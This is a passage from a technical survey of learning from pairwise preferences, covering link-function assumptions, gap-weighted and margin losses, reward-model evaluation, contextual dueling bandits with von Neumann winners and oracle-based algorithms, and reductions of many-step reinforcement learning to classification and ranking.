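| RSPO | Ranks comparisons against each other, so that wins have larger score gaps than losses | The same order for simple classes, usually slower for rich ones |

In the table, $v$ again measures the complexity of the class. OSPO can use an imprecise estimate of the link because the estimation error enters the bound only through second-order terms. With a smooth link, this estimation error is too small to affect the leading rate. For one type of rich policy class, OSPO's error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ and RSPO's like $n^{-1/12}$. With a million comparisons, these are about 0.03 and 0.32, ignoring constants.

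The guarantees require data rich enough to contain chains like the one above. They also require a minimum probability for every response that the reference policy can give. This minimum is tiny for long texts, and the constant in the bound depends on it, so the theory gives little indication of how many comparisons a language model needs. The same link must also apply to every prompt. If the link can vary from pair to pair, and the only assumption is that the better response wins more than half the time, the labels generally show only which response is better. Kallus notes that the learner may then find a reward function that has the right signs but leads to a different policy.

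The theory also doesn't cover the 30/70 example, because the best policy there uses different styles on different prompts and isn't in the policy class. Kallus says that each method should then end up with the policy that best fits its own objective, and that this policy may explain the labels well but still earn less reward.

In simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods worked well when the link was logistic. As the link moved away from the logistic curve, DPO got worse, PSPO stayed roughly level and OSPO performed best throughout. RSPO also got worse, because its trainable version replaces the ranking objective with a logistic loss. Kallus repeated the test with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and simulated labels on 5,000 prompts. A wrong link again hurt DPO more than it hurt the new methods, but there were only four runs, and he advises reading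 the results qualitatively.

### Asking people for the size of the gap

The assumption of a single link is questionable. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two pairs of answers. The worse answer contains an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. Nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both cases, so any common link assigns both mistakes a similar cost.

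No algorithm can always find the most preferred policy from win-or-lose labels alone. The proof considers two prompts and two policies, each of which is better on one of the prompts. Two people can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would give identical labels, so an algorithm must choose the same policy for both of them, and one of them would prefer the other policy. The proof assumes labels without noise, so it doesn't contradict Kallus, who gets information about the size of the gap between responses from how often labellers disagree.

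Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers, who reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Their training method, CDPO, uses DPO's score gap $z$ but minimises $(z-w)^2$, where $w$ is the stated amount. The reduction is then a regression with observed gaps as targets, so it needs no link function.

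To test whether the amounts help with trade-offs, the researchers used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which policy they preferred overall. Over 401 cases, CDPO selected the preferred policy 90% of the time and DPO 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. (The figures can add up to more than 100% because some labellers were indifferent.)

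The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the new dataset. CDPO and DPO had similar accuracy, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When pairs were weighted by willingness to pay, accuracy was 56.7% for CDPO and 52.8% for DPO. CDPO did worse on pairs that differed only in style, with 55.6% against DPO's 66.7%. This is expected when costs differ, because CDPO accepts more low-cost mistakes to avoid high-cost ones. However, labellers did not have to pay the amounts they stated, and the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes any information about which labellers care more overall.

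In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), labellers answer an easier question. They see two comparisons and say which preference is stronger. RSPO also ranks comparisons, but infers the ranking from noise in the labels. In the 30/70 example, a labeller would say that the preference for the detailed style on the 30% of prompts is stronger. This alone doesn't determine which style is better on average, because the detailed style is better only if that preference is more than $7/3$ times as strong as the opposite preference on the other 70%.

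### Weights and margins from estimated gaps

Most methods that adjust for the size of the gap don't ask people about it. They take an estimated gap $m$ from ratings or from a reward model and use it in the logistic loss in one of two ways:

$$\text{weight: } -m\log\sigma(z)\qquad\qquad\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(z-m)$$

A weight makes a pair count for more when the model can't fit every pair. A weight that doesn't depend on which response the labeller chose leaves the best score gap for each pair, considered separately, unchanged, whereas a margin changes that gap.

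Weighting each comparison by the true gap gives the correct cost only if the labels are free of noise. Misordering a pair with gap $\Delta$ raises the expected rate of disagreement with the labels by $2\sigma(\Delta)-1$. Multiplying by $\Delta$ therefore gives a cost of $\Delta\,(2\sigma(\Delta)-1)$ instead of $\Delta$, which overweights large gaps relative to small ones. In the 30/70 example, this still selects the detailed style. But if only 18% of prompts favoured the detailed style by 4 and the rest favoured the brief style by 1, the brief style would be better by $0.82\times1-0.18\times4=0.1$ on average. Weighting by the gap would still select the detailed style, because it would assign a cost of 0.69 to choosing the brief style and 0.38 to choosing the detailed style. The correct weight under the Bradley–Terry model is $\Delta/(2\sigma(\Delta)-1)$, which is 2.2 for a gap of 1 and 4.1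 for a gap of 4. Alternatively, the learner can replace each noisy label with the sign of the estimated gap and use the size of that gap as the weight.

Noise isn't a problem when a computer can calculate the reward exactly. In *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) train programs to solve problems such as planning a route that collects the most valuable prizes within a distance limit. They give each pair of solutions the weight $1+\lambda\Delta/\bar\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap in the batch and $\lambda$ controls how much the gap matters. With $\lambda=1$, a near tie has a weight of about 1 and a pair with three times the average gap has a weight of 4. They report that this consistently beats unweighted preference training on four types of problem.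 They say their theory shows only a local resemblance to ordinary reinforcement learning, and doesn't prove that weighting leads to higher reward or even that training converges.

Chittepu and colleagues use comparisons between preferences to set margins. For each pair of preferences, the loss requires the score gap of the stronger one to exceed the current score gap of the weaker one. They trained Llama models on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's ratings to simulate the labels. One version compared every preference with two weaker ones, so that all preferences counted equally. Its accuracy in ordering test pairs was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. The competing methods included a version of DPO that used the actual rating gaps as margins.

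Another version paired preferences at random, so a strong preference was more often the stronger of its pair. It ordered fewer pairs correctly, but its score gaps tracked the rating gaps more closely, and it beat all the competing methods on RewardBench. The researchers found that getting more weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones can make the generated answers worse, even though training for accuracy assigns both kinds of mistake the same cost.

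Without ratings or exact rewards, weighting by the gap is circular. Whitfill and Slocum object that earlier methods took the strength of each preference from a reward model trained on win-or-lose labels. The weights then depend on the same link that they were supposed to make unnecessary. The procedure can still be useful if the reward model can represent differences that the policy can't. For two options, let $\hat\Delta$ be the estimated gap and suppose the classifier trains on its sign with weight $|\hat\Delta|$. The policy's regret is then at most

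$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\Delta-\Delta|+\text{the classifier's weighted regret}$$

so a good estimate of the gaps gives a good policy. If the reward model in the 30/70 example estimated the gap of 4 as 2, even a perfect classifier would choose the brief style and lose 0.5. The bound in that case is $0.3\times2=0.6$.

### Reward-model accuracy and policy regret

Developers usually measure a reward model by the share of test pairs it orders correctly, which again gives every mistake the same cost. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 pairings.

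They then optimized a policy against each substitute and measured the gain in true reward as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the true reward directly. They call this fraction regret, although higher values are better. The table shows how strongly it correlated with the substitute's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Method of optimization | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
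| Best-of-$N$ sampling | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Wen and colleagues call this a weak correlation, though many researchers would call it moderate. In a straight-line fit, accuracy explains about 57% of the variation for best-of-$N$ and 41% for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. For mathematics prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the PPO policy was only 0.15. *Preference learning made easy* also cites earlier evidence that ranking accuracy correlates only weakly with win rate.

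The choice of test pairs also matters. For best-of-$N$, accuracy predicted policy quality best when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, it predicted quality best when they compared excellent responses with middling ones. The researchers suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so the policy gives mostly high-ranking responses and mistakes among those matter most. The cost of a reward model's mistake therefore depends on the policy as well as on the reward gap. Schweisthal and colleagues found a similar effect on school mathematics problems, where the score of the selected answers kept rising as $N$ increased, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

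The experiment by Wen and colleagues may overstate or understate the problem in practice. The "true" rewards were also reward models, and the errors came from random label flips, whereas real reward models tend to share systematic errors, such as scoring long answers too highly. PPO also ran without a KL penalty, so the policy could exploit reward errors more easily. The 90 pairings come from only ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent tests would.

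## Learning from live comparisons with a classification oracle

Measuring win rate against a fixed reference policy gives every response a fixed cost, but a policy that beats the reference may still lose to another policy the developers could have trained. A more demanding goal is to find a policy that no other policy in a class beats. The opponent then changes during training, so the costs change too.

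*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) studies this goal for a learner that requests comparisons as it learns. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, picks two options and observes only which one wins. The motivating example was web search, where an engine can mix two rankings of the same pages and use people's clicks to infer which ranking they prefer.

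Let $P(a,b)$ be the chance that option $a$ wins minus the chance that $b$ wins. It lies between −1 and 1, and swapping the options changes its sign. The learner's regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[P_t(\pi(x_t),a_t)+P_t(\pi(x_t),b_t)\big]$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of policies, $x_t$ is the context and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the learner's two options. An average regret of 0.1 per round means that some fixed policy would have beaten the learner's options 55% of the time.

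When regret counts both options in a comparison, exploring adds to it. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, point out that when one option is best, the regret is zero only if the learner compares that option with itself, which gives no new information. They also describe a weaker measure that counts only the better of the two options, which may suit a user who sees two answers and uses the one they like more.

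### When no single policy is best

Suppose someone asks what to cook for dinner, and the model can suggest an omelette, a curry or a salad. 40% of labellers rank them omelette, curry, salad, another 20% rank them curry, salad, omelette, and the other 40% rank them salad, omelette, curry. Each labeller is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, because 80% prefer the omelette to the curry, 60% prefer the curry to the salad, and 60% prefer the salad to the omelette.

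| $P(\text{row},\text{column})$ | Omelette | Curry | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omelette | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Curry | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Salad | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank the omelette first, because it wins the most comparisons overall. A policy that always suggests the omelette would still lose 60% of the time to one that always suggests the salad.

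Policies can form a cycle even when the Bradley–Terry model holds on every prompt. Suppose a class contains three policies, which earn these rewards on three equally common prompts:

| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The first policy's reward is higher than the second's by 1 on two prompts and lower by 2 on the other, so its win rate is $(2\sigma(1)+\sigma(-2))/3\approx0.53$. The second beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the first, although all three have the same average reward. The cycle arises because the link function compresses large reward gaps. A policy that chose the best response to every prompt would beat all three, but it isn't in the policy class.

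Much of the earlier work on dueling bandits assumed that one option, called a Condorcet winner, beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues tested this assumption on 136 search-ranking methods with simulated clicks, and found that the chance of a Condorcet winner fell quickly as they compared more methods at once.

### The von Neumann winner

A random choice between options can be unbeaten even when no single option is. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities $w$ such that

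$$\sum_a w(a)\,P(a,b)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every option } b$$

For the dinner prompt, the mixture suggests the omelette with probability 0.2, the curry with probability 0.2 and the salad with probability 0.6. Against an opponent who always suggests the omelette, the curry contributes $0.2\times(-0.6)=-0.12$ and the salad contributes $0.6\times0.2=0.12$, so the mixture ties. It also ties with the curry and with the salad.

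A von Neumann winner always exists. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a probability for every option, and one player gains whatever the other loses. Whoever chooses second can copy the first player and tie, so the first player can't guarantee more than zero. But von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that neither player gains by choosing second, so the first player can guarantee exactly zero. The probabilities that do so are a von Neumann winner.

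Duplicate options don't affect this solution. If the list had four identical omelettes, the salad would replace the omelette as the option with the best average record, but the von Neumann winner would still give omelettes a total probability of 0.2, divided among the copies. This matters because a large class may contain many policies that behave identically.

With contexts, the players choose between policies instead of options, and the expected result is

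$$M(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(\pi(x),\rho(x))\big]$$

The von Neumann winner is then a mixture of policies. For each prompt, the learner draws a policy at random from it and gives that policy's response. In the search-ranking data, more than a million sets of options were sampled, and no von Neumann winner used more than five options. Most used one or three.

### Two learners in competition

With a million policies, the table of $M$ has $10^{12}$ entries, too many for the learner to fill in. The first algorithm of Dudík and colleagues, SparringEXP4.P, finds an approximate solution by playing the game repeatedly. It runs two copies of the standard learning algorithm Exp4.P, each of which keeps a weight for every policy. In each round, each copy picks one of the two options to be compared. The copy whose option wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives −1. Each copy learns to do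 well against the other's past choices, so their average play approaches a von Neumann winner.

For $K$ options, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. But time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies, $|\Pi|$, which makes large classes impractical.

### Passing comparisons to the oracle

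The other two algorithms replace the list of weights with a cost-sensitive classification oracle, which finds the lowest-cost policy in $\Pi$ for any costs the learner supplies.

Both algorithms begin with $m$ rounds of exploration, in which the learner picks each pair of options uniformly at random. Suppose round $i$ compares $a_i$ with $b_i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if $a_i$ wins and −1 if it loses. The learner then estimates the preferences in that round as

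$$\hat P_i(a_i,b_i)=K^2r_i,\qquad \hat P_i(a,b)=0\ \text{ for every other pair}$$

The factor $K^2$ is an importance weight, because each ordered pair is selected with probability $1/K^2$. Averaging $\hat P_i(\pi(x_i),\rho(x_i))$ over the rounds gives an estimate $\hat M(\pi,\rho)$ for any two policies. With high probability, all these estimates are within about $K\sqrt{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/m}$ of their true values. The learner can then solve the estimated game without collecting more comparisons.

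SparringFPL solves it with two players that use a method called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. In each step, the first player looks for a policy that would have done well against all the second player's earlier policies, and the second player does the reverse. Up to a common scale factor, they pass these costs to the oracle for context $i$:

| Player | Option | Cost before noise |
|---|---|---|
| First | $a_i$ | $-K^2r_i\times$ number of the second player's earlier policies that chose $b_i$ |
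| Second | $b_i$ | $K^2r_i\times$ number of the first player's earlier policies that chose $a_i$ |
| Either | Any other | 0 |

Suppose round $i$ compared the omelette with the salad, and the salad won. Then $K^2r_i=-9$. If six of the second player's ten earlier policies chose the salad on this prompt, the omelette has a cost of $54$ for the first player. If four of the first player's ten policies chose the omelette, the salad has a cost of $-36$ for the second player, which favors choosing it.

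Each player adds fresh random noise to the cost of every option before calling the oracle. Without the noise, a small change in the costs could make a player switch between very different policies, and the opponent could exploit this. After $N$ steps, the algorithm outputs a mixture that gives probability $1/N$ to each of the $N$ policies the oracle returned for the first player.

### Moving a mixture by small steps

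ProjectedGD solves the same estimated game by keeping a current mixture and improving it gradually. Each step has three parts:

1. The algorithm finds the strongest opponent of the current mixture with one oracle call. In this call, option $b_i$ costs $K^2r_i$ times the probability that the mixture chooses $a_i$ on context $i$, and all other options cost 0.
2. Wherever this opponent chose $b_i$, the algorithm raises the mixture's weight on $a_i$ slightly if $a_i$ won the comparison, and lowers it if $a_i$ lost.
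3. The new weights usually don't correspond to any mixture of policies in the class, so the algorithm searches for a mixture close to them. It calls the oracle with each option's cost set to its current weight minus its target weight. The oracle returns a policy that favours options with too little weight, and the algorithm blends a small share of this policy into the mixture. It then repeats the call with the updated weights.

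The algorithm outputs the average of its mixtures over all steps. Each update uses a policy returned by the oracle, so the algorithm never has to list every policy in the class.

### The price of the oracle

A mixture is an $\varepsilon$-approximate von Neumann winner if no policy's expected result against it exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, no policy beats it more than 55% of the time. The table gives the order of each requirement, where $\Psi=\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$ and $b$ is the number of bits needed to store one policy.

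| Algorithm | Comparisons | Oracle calls | Memory | Regret over $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparringEXP4.P | $K\Psi/\varepsilon^2$ | None | Proportional to $\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | $\sqrt{KT\Psi}$ |
| SparringFPL | $K^2\Psi/\varepsilon^2$ | $K^6\Psi/\varepsilon^4$ | $b$ × oracle calls | $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}\Psi^{1/3}$ |
| ProjectedGD | $K^2\Psi/\varepsilon^2$ | $K^8/\varepsilon^4$ | $b$ × oracle calls | $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}\Psi^{1/3}$ |

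With three options, a million policies, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constant factors, SparringEXP4.P needs about 5,000 comparisons and the oracle-based algorithms need about 15,000. SparringFPL also makes about 120 million oracle calls and ProjectedGD about 66 million, and each call solves a full classification problem. Including the constants from its proof raises ProjectedGD's total to about 85 billion calls. Enumerating a million policies would take much less computation, so the oracle is worthwhile only for far larger classes. With $10^{100}$ policies, enumeration is impossible, but the bound on ProjectedGD's oracle calls stays the same and the number of comparisons rises only to about 210,000.

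The oracle-based algorithms also have higher regret when the learner must perform well during training. They explore at random first and then use the resulting mixture for the remaining rounds. A longer exploration phase gives a better mixture but delays its use, and the best compromise makes regret grow as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds with the same three options and million policies, the regret is about 53,000, compared with 7,100 for SparringEXP4.P, again ignoring constants. The learner also has to know $T$ in advance to decide how long to explore.

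### Reaching the optimal rate with a regression oracle

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, achieve regret that grows as $\sqrt T$ without enumerating policies. They replace the classification oracle with an online regression oracle, which predicts the result of each comparison and then learns from the outcome. Over any sequence of comparisons, the oracle's total squared error may exceed that of the best function in a class $\mathcal{F}$ by at most a known amount, $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}$.

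Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, asks the oracle in each round to predict $P(a,b)$ for every pair of options. Calling the predictions $\hat Y$, it then finds probabilities $p$ that satisfy

$$\sum_b \hat Y(i,b)\,p(b)+\frac{2}{\gamma\,p(i)}\ \le\ \frac{5K}{\gamma}\quad\text{for every option } i$$

The number $\gamma$ controls exploration. The algorithm draws both options independently from $p$, observes the winner and passes the result to the oracle.

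The first term is option $i$'s predicted advantage over the mixture. Keeping it small makes the mixture close to a von Neumann winner for the predicted preferences. The second term prevents any option's probability from becoming too small. If option $i$ is predicted to lose to the mixture by $d$, its probability must be at least $2/(5K+\gamma d)$, so the learner keeps trying bad options, but rarely. If the predictions for the dinner prompt are correct, the probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 satisfy the condition.

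The condition ensures that the expected regret in each round is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\times\text{expected squared prediction error}+\frac{5K}{\gamma}$$

An opponent can beat the mixture by a wide margin only if the predictions are wrong for some pair of options. The mixture compares every pair often enough that such errors raise the squared error, which the oracle keeps low. Summing the regret over all rounds and choosing the best $\gamma$ gives a total of at most $\sqrt{5KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}}$.

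For a finite class, $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}$ is at most $2\ln|\mathcal{F}|$. With three options, a million candidate functions and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 20,000, or 0.02 per round. This figure includes the constants and uses a stricter measure of regret, in which the opponent knows the true expected preferences and can choose a new best response to every prompt. The extra computation in each round is $K(K-1)/2$ predictions and a small optimisation problem, and the learner doesn't have to store a long list of policies.

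The regret rate depends on the quality of the regression oracle. For linear functions of $d$ features, one oracle gives regret of order $\sqrt{dKT\log(T/d)}$. Simple online gradient descent gives regret of order $K^{1/2}T^{3/4}$, which grows faster in $T$ than the $T^{2/3}$ regret of the classification-based algorithms.

### What realizability adds

The guarantee for MinMaxDB requires realizability, meaning that some function in $\mathcal{F}$ gives the true expected preference for every pair of options in every context. The preferences can contain cycles and needn't come from a reward function. But realizability is a stronger assumption than those of Dudík and colleagues, whose guarantees are relative to the best policies in $\Pi$ and don't assume that any of these policies is good or that any model of the preferences is correct.

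Saha and Krishnamurthy use an example to show why it is hard to drop this assumption. Suppose option $a$ always beats $b$ and ties with $c$, while $b$ beats $c$ by a small unknown amount $\varepsilon$. The regret of always choosing $c$ is $\varepsilon$, and the learner can measure it only by comparing $b$ with $c$. Each such comparison adds ½ to the regret, because always choosing $a$ would have beaten $b$. Proofs for oracle-based algorithms in ordinary bandit problems typically require accurate estimates of every policy's regret, and obtaining those estimates here would make the total regret grow in proportion to $T$. The example rules out this method of proof, but an algorithm analyzed another way might still work without the assumption.

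*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) has since achieved the $\sqrt T$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, for ordinary contextual bandits, where the learner picks one option and sees its cost. The algorithm uses an exact cost-sensitive oracle and needs no realizability assumption. The theorem assumes that an adversary fixes all the cost functions before play begins, so it doesn't cover two copies of the algorithm competing, where each copy's costs depend on what the other has learned. The number of oracle calls is polynomial, but for 1,000 rounds, three options and a million policies, the paper's parameters lead to more than $10^{100}$ calls per round.

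The problem is easier under the stronger assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the learner can also choose a response to each prompt separately, every prompt has a best response and no mixture is needed. For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, prove a regret bound over $T$ rounds of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, up to logarithmic factors in $T$. The bound depends on the number of possible responses, $K$, only through its logarithm, because each comparison also gives information about other responses with similar features. With 4,096 features and the $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, the bound falls below 1 per round after about 4.4 million comparisons, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors in $T$.

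*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to reward functions that needn't be linear. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, earlier bounds for such classes included a factor of roughly $e^{2B}$ (about 22,000 for $B=5$) because of near-certain comparisons. The paper's algorithm picks the response with the highest estimated reward and compares it with one that also looks good but whose relative reward is uncertain. This removes the exponential factor from the main term of the bound, though it remains in a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$. Each round requires a search over every response and every reward function that fits the data well, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network.

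### How well the theory fits language models

The protocol matches single-prompt training well. Developers draw prompts from a collection, sample two responses to each and ask which is better, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. In a conversation or a task with many steps, earlier responses change what comes later, so learning from general preferences requires other methods.

A developer could also use a mixture of policies in principle, because a language model already chooses its words at random and a different model could be selected for each prompt. Storage is a problem, though, because a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes. A mixture of 66 million such models, the number of oracle calls ProjectedGD makes in the three-option example, could need about 0.9 exabytes. The small mixtures in the search-ranking data suggest that a few models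 might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The algorithms also assume a short list of options. If every text is an option, random exploration will almost never produce two sensible answers, and MinMaxDB can't make a prediction for every pair. Even with a shortlist of sixteen sampled candidates, a million policies and $\varepsilon=0.1$, random exploration takes about 430,000 comparisons, and ProjectedGD makes about 43 trillion oracle calls. With that shortlist, MinMaxDB needs predictions for only 120 pairs per prompt, which is feasible for a neural preference model.

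An exact classification oracle is the hardest part to provide. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding the lowest-cost policy, and nobody can check whether it has. The task is especially hard with SparringFPL, because most of the costs it passes to the oracle are noise, and the oracle still has to find the policy that fits them best. Dudík and colleagues hope that ordinary classification algorithms can replace the oracle, but their theorems cover only exact answers.

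A regression oracle is closer to normal practice, since developers routinely train networks to predict which response people will prefer. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that earlier experiments with ordinary bandits suggest regression-based methods may work better in practice. But their theorem requires an oracle that predicts well on every sequence of comparisons, while developers usually train networks offline on a fixed dataset. *Taming the Monster Every Context*, a 2026 paper on ordinary contextual bandits, notes that guarantees for offline regression oracles have been limited to contexts drawn independently from one distribution. Prompts drawn from a fixed collection can meet that condition, but changing user traffic may not.

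Guarantees for neural networks exist, but they apply to networks of unrealistic size. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) lists a 2024 method whose regret over $T$ comparisons grows as $\sqrt T$, provided the network's width grows at least as fast as $T^{14}$. For 100 comparisons, that is a width of about $10^{28}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

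## Many-step tasks: reductions to ranking, regression and ordinary reinforcement learning

In a conversation, a course of medical treatment or the control of a robot, each choice changes the situations that follow. The situation at each step is the state, and the choice made there is the action. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions.

In a many-step task, a classifier's mistakes change the inputs it receives later. Suppose a program learns a 100-step task from examples of good behaviour and errs on 1% of the states in those examples. If its first mistake leads to a state unlike any in the examples, and every later action is then wrong too, it takes about 37 wrong actions per run on average, compared with one if mistakes didn't affect later states.

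### A classifier for every step

Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, deal with this problem by training a separate classifier for each of $T$ steps, starting with the first. The first classifier learns which action gives the highest expected total reward if an optimal policy makes all the later choices. Each later classifier does the same in the states that the earlier classifiers' choices lead to. Each step is a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which an action's cost is the expected reward lost by taking it instead of the best action, assuming all later choices are optimal.

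The regret of the resulting policy equals the sum of the $T$ classifiers' regrets. Suppose an optimal policy earns 10 in a three-step task. The total falls to 9 if the first classifier makes the first choice, to 8.5 if the second classifier also makes the second, and to 8 if the third also makes the third. The classifiers' regrets are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to the policy's regret of 2. The same subtraction proves the result for any number of steps, even if the environment is random or the learner observes only part of the state.

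If every classifier has regret $r$, the policy's regret is therefore $Tr$. The growth matters more after a further reduction to binary classification. With sensitive error-correcting output codes, the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)\le 4\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\rho_t Z_t}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the binary regret at step $t$ and $Z_t$ is the expected total cost of all the actions there. In the earlier example with a single decision, this bound was 0.07. Ten such steps raise it to 0.7, and getting back to 0.07 would take a binary regret a hundred times smaller at each step. $Z_t$ can also grow with the length of the task, because an early mistake may forfeit the reward from every later step.

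An earlier method, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, trains the classifier for the last step first, so a wrong choice at the first step can lead to states that the classifiers for later steps never trained on. Training from first to last avoids this, but each classifier is trained as if all later choices will be perfect. It may choose a risky action that succeeds only if nothing goes wrong afterwards. Langford and Zadrozny acknowledge that the training of early classifiers should account for later mistakes.

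A bigger limitation is that the theorem doesn't supply the training data. To calculate the costs, the learner would have to know how much reward an optimal policy earns after each action, and finding an optimal policy is the original problem. Langford and Zadrozny suggest that a person who already knows how to do the task could guide the learner through the remaining steps. The number of guided steps grows in proportion to $mT^2|\mathcal{A}|$, where $m$ is the number of examples per step, $T$ is the number of steps in the task and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With 100 examples per step, ten steps and four actions, the person would have to guide the learner through about 40,000 steps.

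### Improving a policy by classification

Classification-based policy iteration replaces the unknown optimal policy with the learner's current policy. In the version that Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos (2010), in *Analysis of a Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithm*, call Direct Policy Iteration, each iteration has three steps:

1. The learner samples $N$ states from a fixed distribution.
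2. In each state, it tries every action and then follows the current policy, repeating this $M$ times. The average total reward, $\hat Q(x,a)$, estimates the value of action $a$ in state $x$.
3. A classifier chooses the policy in the class that minimises the average of $\max_a \hat Q(x,a)-\hat Q(x,\pi(x))$ over the sampled states.

The new policy becomes the current one, and the process repeats. Some earlier methods minimised the number of states in which the policy failed to choose the best action. Direct Policy Iteration instead sets the cost of each mistake to the estimated reward it loses. An earlier bound became useless when the two best actions in some state were nearly equal in value. Lazaric and colleagues avoid this problem because choosing the slightly worse action loses almost no reward.

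The bounds are proved for two actions. In each iteration, the average loss is at most an approximation error plus terms of order $\sqrt{h/N}$ and $1/\sqrt{MN}$, ignoring logarithms, where $h$ measures the complexity of the policy class. The approximation error is the worst-case loss when the class can't represent the improvement implied by the estimates, and more data won't reduce it.

One run per action in each state is enough, because the estimates used to train the classifier only need to be accurate on average across states. With 10,000 runs per action, a learner could sample 100 states and try each action 100 times in each, or sample 10,000 states and try each action once. The $1/\sqrt{MN}$ term is the same either way, but the $\sqrt{h/N}$ term is ten times smaller with 10,000 states.

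These errors add up over iterations. If rewards $t$ steps ahead are weighted by $\gamma^t$, the bound for the final policy multiplies the error per iteration by at least $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. The factor is larger if the policies visit states that the sampling distribution rarely includes. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any sampled state.

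### Ranking actions by comparing runs

When there are two actions and each is run once, Direct Policy Iteration trains on a label for the action that had the higher total reward, weighted by the difference between the two totals. A person who watches both runs can usually supply the label but not the weight.

Preference-based policy iteration uses only the labels. In each sampled state, the learner tries the available actions, follows the current policy afterwards, and compares the resulting trajectories. It then trains a label ranker, which predicts an ordering of all the actions for each state, and the new policy picks the top-ranked action.

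Ranking can use data that some classification methods discard. One earlier method adds a training example only when one action is better than all the others with high confidence. If two actions are equally good and both are clearly better than a third, that method gets no example from that state. A ranker still gets two preferences, one for each good action over the third.

The theory behind the method doesn't require a numerical reward. It allows some pairs of trajectories to be incomparable, as when one medical treatment controls a disease better but has worse side effects. It compares policies by stochastic dominance, which means that one policy is at least as good as another if, for every trajectory, it has at least as high a chance of producing that trajectory or a better one. Suppose one policy has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of good, fair and bad outcomes, and another has 0.4, 0.3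 and 0.3. The first dominates because it has a higher chance of a good outcome and a higher chance of at least a fair one. If a third policy's probabilities are 0.6, 0 and 0.4, neither it nor the first dominates the other, so there may be no single best policy.

One of the method's two case studies is medical therapy planning. Previous work on this problem gave a patient's death a reward of −60, but it is hard to justify that number over −30 or −600. Using comparisons avoids having to choose a number. Chess is a natural source of comparisons, because annotators mark moves as good or bad and positions as better for one side, without saying by how much.

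Using only the labels can favor the worse policy when outcomes are random. In the earlier example, a policy that earned 1 a tenth of the time lost nine in ten comparisons to a policy that always earned 0.01, despite having the higher average. A ranker that learns from single runs can misrank actions for the same reason.

### Recovering rewards from a fixed trajectory

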